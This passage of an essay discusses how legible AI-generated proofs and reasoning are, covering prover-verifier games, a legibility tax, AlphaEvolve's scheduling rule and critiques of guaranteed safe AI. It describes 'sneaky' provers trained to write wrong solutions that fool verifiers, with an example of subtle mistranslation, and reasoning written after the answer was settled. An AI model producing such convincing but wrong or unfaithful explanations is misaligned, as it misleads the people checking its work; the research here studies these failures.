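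Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, admits to an obvious bias, but he offers evidence that the present system undervalues explaining mathematics. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of unusually clear introductions to mathematical fields. He said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. Sanderson concedes that judging explanations will always be partly subjective and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". A reader can still test an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

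A recent example shows that explaining a proof later can work well. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Astra found Chair44, a shape whose copies fill three-dimensional space but never in a repeating pattern. Ioannis Tsiokos, who had prompted the model, released a 61-page paper, although he said he could follow only its geometric idea. Chaim Goodman-Strauss later rewrote the proof in eight pages, centred on one diagram.

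Arguments of this kind show that the shapes must group into larger blocks, those blocks into still larger ones, and so on without end. If the pattern repeated after some fixed distance, shifting it by that distance would move each block exactly onto another of the same size. But some blocks are much wider than that distance, so a shifted block would partly overlap its old position, and two separate blocks can't overlap.

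Tsiokos should not have published the paper by Tao's standard, but releasing it allowed Goodman-Strauss to explain it. That was far easier than explaining the Riemann proof would be, because the paper was short and its picture of the shape gave an important clue. Accepting proofs before they are understood depends on someone with the right expertise volunteering to explain them, which is why Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for exposition and refereeing.

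Developers could make a result easier to explain later by releasing records of how the system found it. Tao told Buzzard and colleagues that the intermediate attempts of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, were in some ways more interesting than its final results. Chow cautioned that recording every wrong turn can make an argument harder to follow. Developers could avoid this problem by releasing the record separately from the paper.

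### How much accuracy legibility costs

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

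To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover should always write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role.

Each round starts by training a new verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover is then trained in both roles against this verifier until its wrong solutions are as convincing as its right ones. Some of its solutions become examples for the next verifier, so the same tricks stop working and the prover has to find subtler ones.

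The reward that worked best also shows how accuracy can suffer. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem. The table gives the verifier's score for each, relative to the average of the four.

| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

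The helpful prover gets no more reward for solution C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for solution D, which is wrong. This pushes the prover away from methods the verifier can't follow, presumably including some that would solve harder problems.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. But its accuracy had improved only about half as much as it would have with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". The size gap between prover and verifier seems to matter. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and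 when it was a tenth of its usual size, training became unstable.

Kim and Lee suspected that the tax arises because a model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the same answers. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals, a difference of about one problem in their test of 1,024. A single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way scored only 22.3%, though they suggest it may also have scored low because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

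Other experiments from 2026 also suggest that the tax is avoidable, but that rewarding correctness alone doesn't ensure legibility. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the answer from its written reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as clear enough to stand alone if the two attempts agreed. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the reasoning became less clear by this measure on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding a reward for clear reasoning fixed this without reducing accuracy.

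Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how much it helped. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, produced the most useful reasoning, though it was long and repetitive. Shorter reasoning was not more useful here, which is further evidence against judging legibility by length alone.

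These experiments all measure whether a human or machine reader can reach or check an answer. Lean already checks formal proofs, so mathematicians mainly want to know why the theorem is true, and none of the experiments tested whether readers learned that. The experiments do support solving a problem first and explaining it afterwards, as mathematicians usually do. This is safer with a formal proof, because a poor explanation can't make the theorem false.

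### What three kinds of user need

People who cite a theorem rely on its statement, so a readable statement and several independent checks are enough for them. If mathematicians refused to accept a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis until somebody could explain it, all the results that depend on the hypothesis would remain conditional, and none would become more reliable.

Mathematicians could accept a verified theorem without giving its authors full credit. They could list verified theorems in a public registry, where anyone could cite them, and reserve journal publication for papers that explain them. The new projects Tao recommends include Palomar, a registry of formal proofs. Separating acceptance from full credit would give authors a reason to meet Huiberts's demands without making everyone else wait to use the theorems. The incentive would be weaker for a company that wants publicity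 more than journal papers.

For people who deploy a program, legibility matters more when the specification leaves more out. CryptOpt's assembly can stay unreadable because a proof shows that it gives the same answers as a readable original. Legibility matters more for a rule that assigns jobs to computers in a data centre, because no specification defines exactly which assignment is best.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described how AlphaEvolve had found such a rule. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best. Suppose a job would take up a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory. The rule gives that machine the score

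−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. If the job would take half of both on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half the processing power but only a tenth of the memory on another, the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8, so the first machine is better. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal. An engineer can therefore see that the rule avoids using up a machine's processing power while most of its memory is still free, which would leave that memory useless.

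The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google chose it over a neural network partly because it performed better, and partly because people could interpret, debug and predict readable code more easily. Google therefore didn't have to give up performance for legibility. The risk was also low, because the rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad choice wastes capacity but doesn't break anything.

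Safety results are the hardest case, because somebody has to decide whether a proof about a mathematical model applies to a real system. For example, suppose a controller opens a drain when the water in a 100-litre tank reaches 80 litres. The drain removes 10 litres a second, but the controller may take 2 seconds to react. If water never enters faster than 5 litres a second, the level can't go above 80 + 2 × 5 = 90 litres. A proof of this doesn't cover a storm that sends in 15 litres a second, which could add 30 litres before the drain opens and overflow the tank.

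An engineer could spot this problem from a readable list of assumptions without looking at the proof. Somebody who follows the proof also learns that the same reasoning works for any inflow up to 10 litres a second, since 80 + 2 × 10 = 100 and the drain can then keep up. With an unreadable proof, the engineer would have to guess that a higher limit might work and ask the AI system to prove it. That may be easy for one number but would be much harder for a system with hundreds of assumptions.

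This gap between model and world is the main complaint of critics of "guaranteed safe AI", the approach of proving an AI system safe relative to a model of the world and a safety specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls these the two most substantial published critiques.

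A commenter on Dickson's post noted that engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every server it might contact. Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems that people can verify, and that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws, and instead use approximations that suit particular situations and check them by measurement.

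The critics are right that a proof can't show that its own model is accurate. Safety therefore requires models and specifications that can be read by specialists in the system itself, such as the engineer who knows how much water a storm can bring. Ammann adds that anyone who receives a proof from someone else also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

### Explanations that nobody has checked

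An AI system can usually supply an explanation on request, but the proof checker does not examine it. The sneaky provers showed that a clear text can mislead. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round of training, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, an obvious error. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the prover mistranslated the words into arithmetic, and a formal check doesn't cover that step either.

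An explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Yu and colleagues cut their model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. By the end of training, this hardly changed the answer on 18 of the 40 tasks, so the model had apparently settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. This doesn't matter much for a theorem, because a good explanation is useful however the system found the proof. It matters more when people ask an AI system why it chose a design so they can predict what it will choose next time.

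People can check parts of an explanation by linking its claims to lemmas that Lean has verified, as Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof does. They can also test an explanation by using it. If an AI system says the tank is safe because the drain can keep up with any inflow below 10 litres a second, an engineer can ask for a formal proof that the tank is safe at 9 litres a second.
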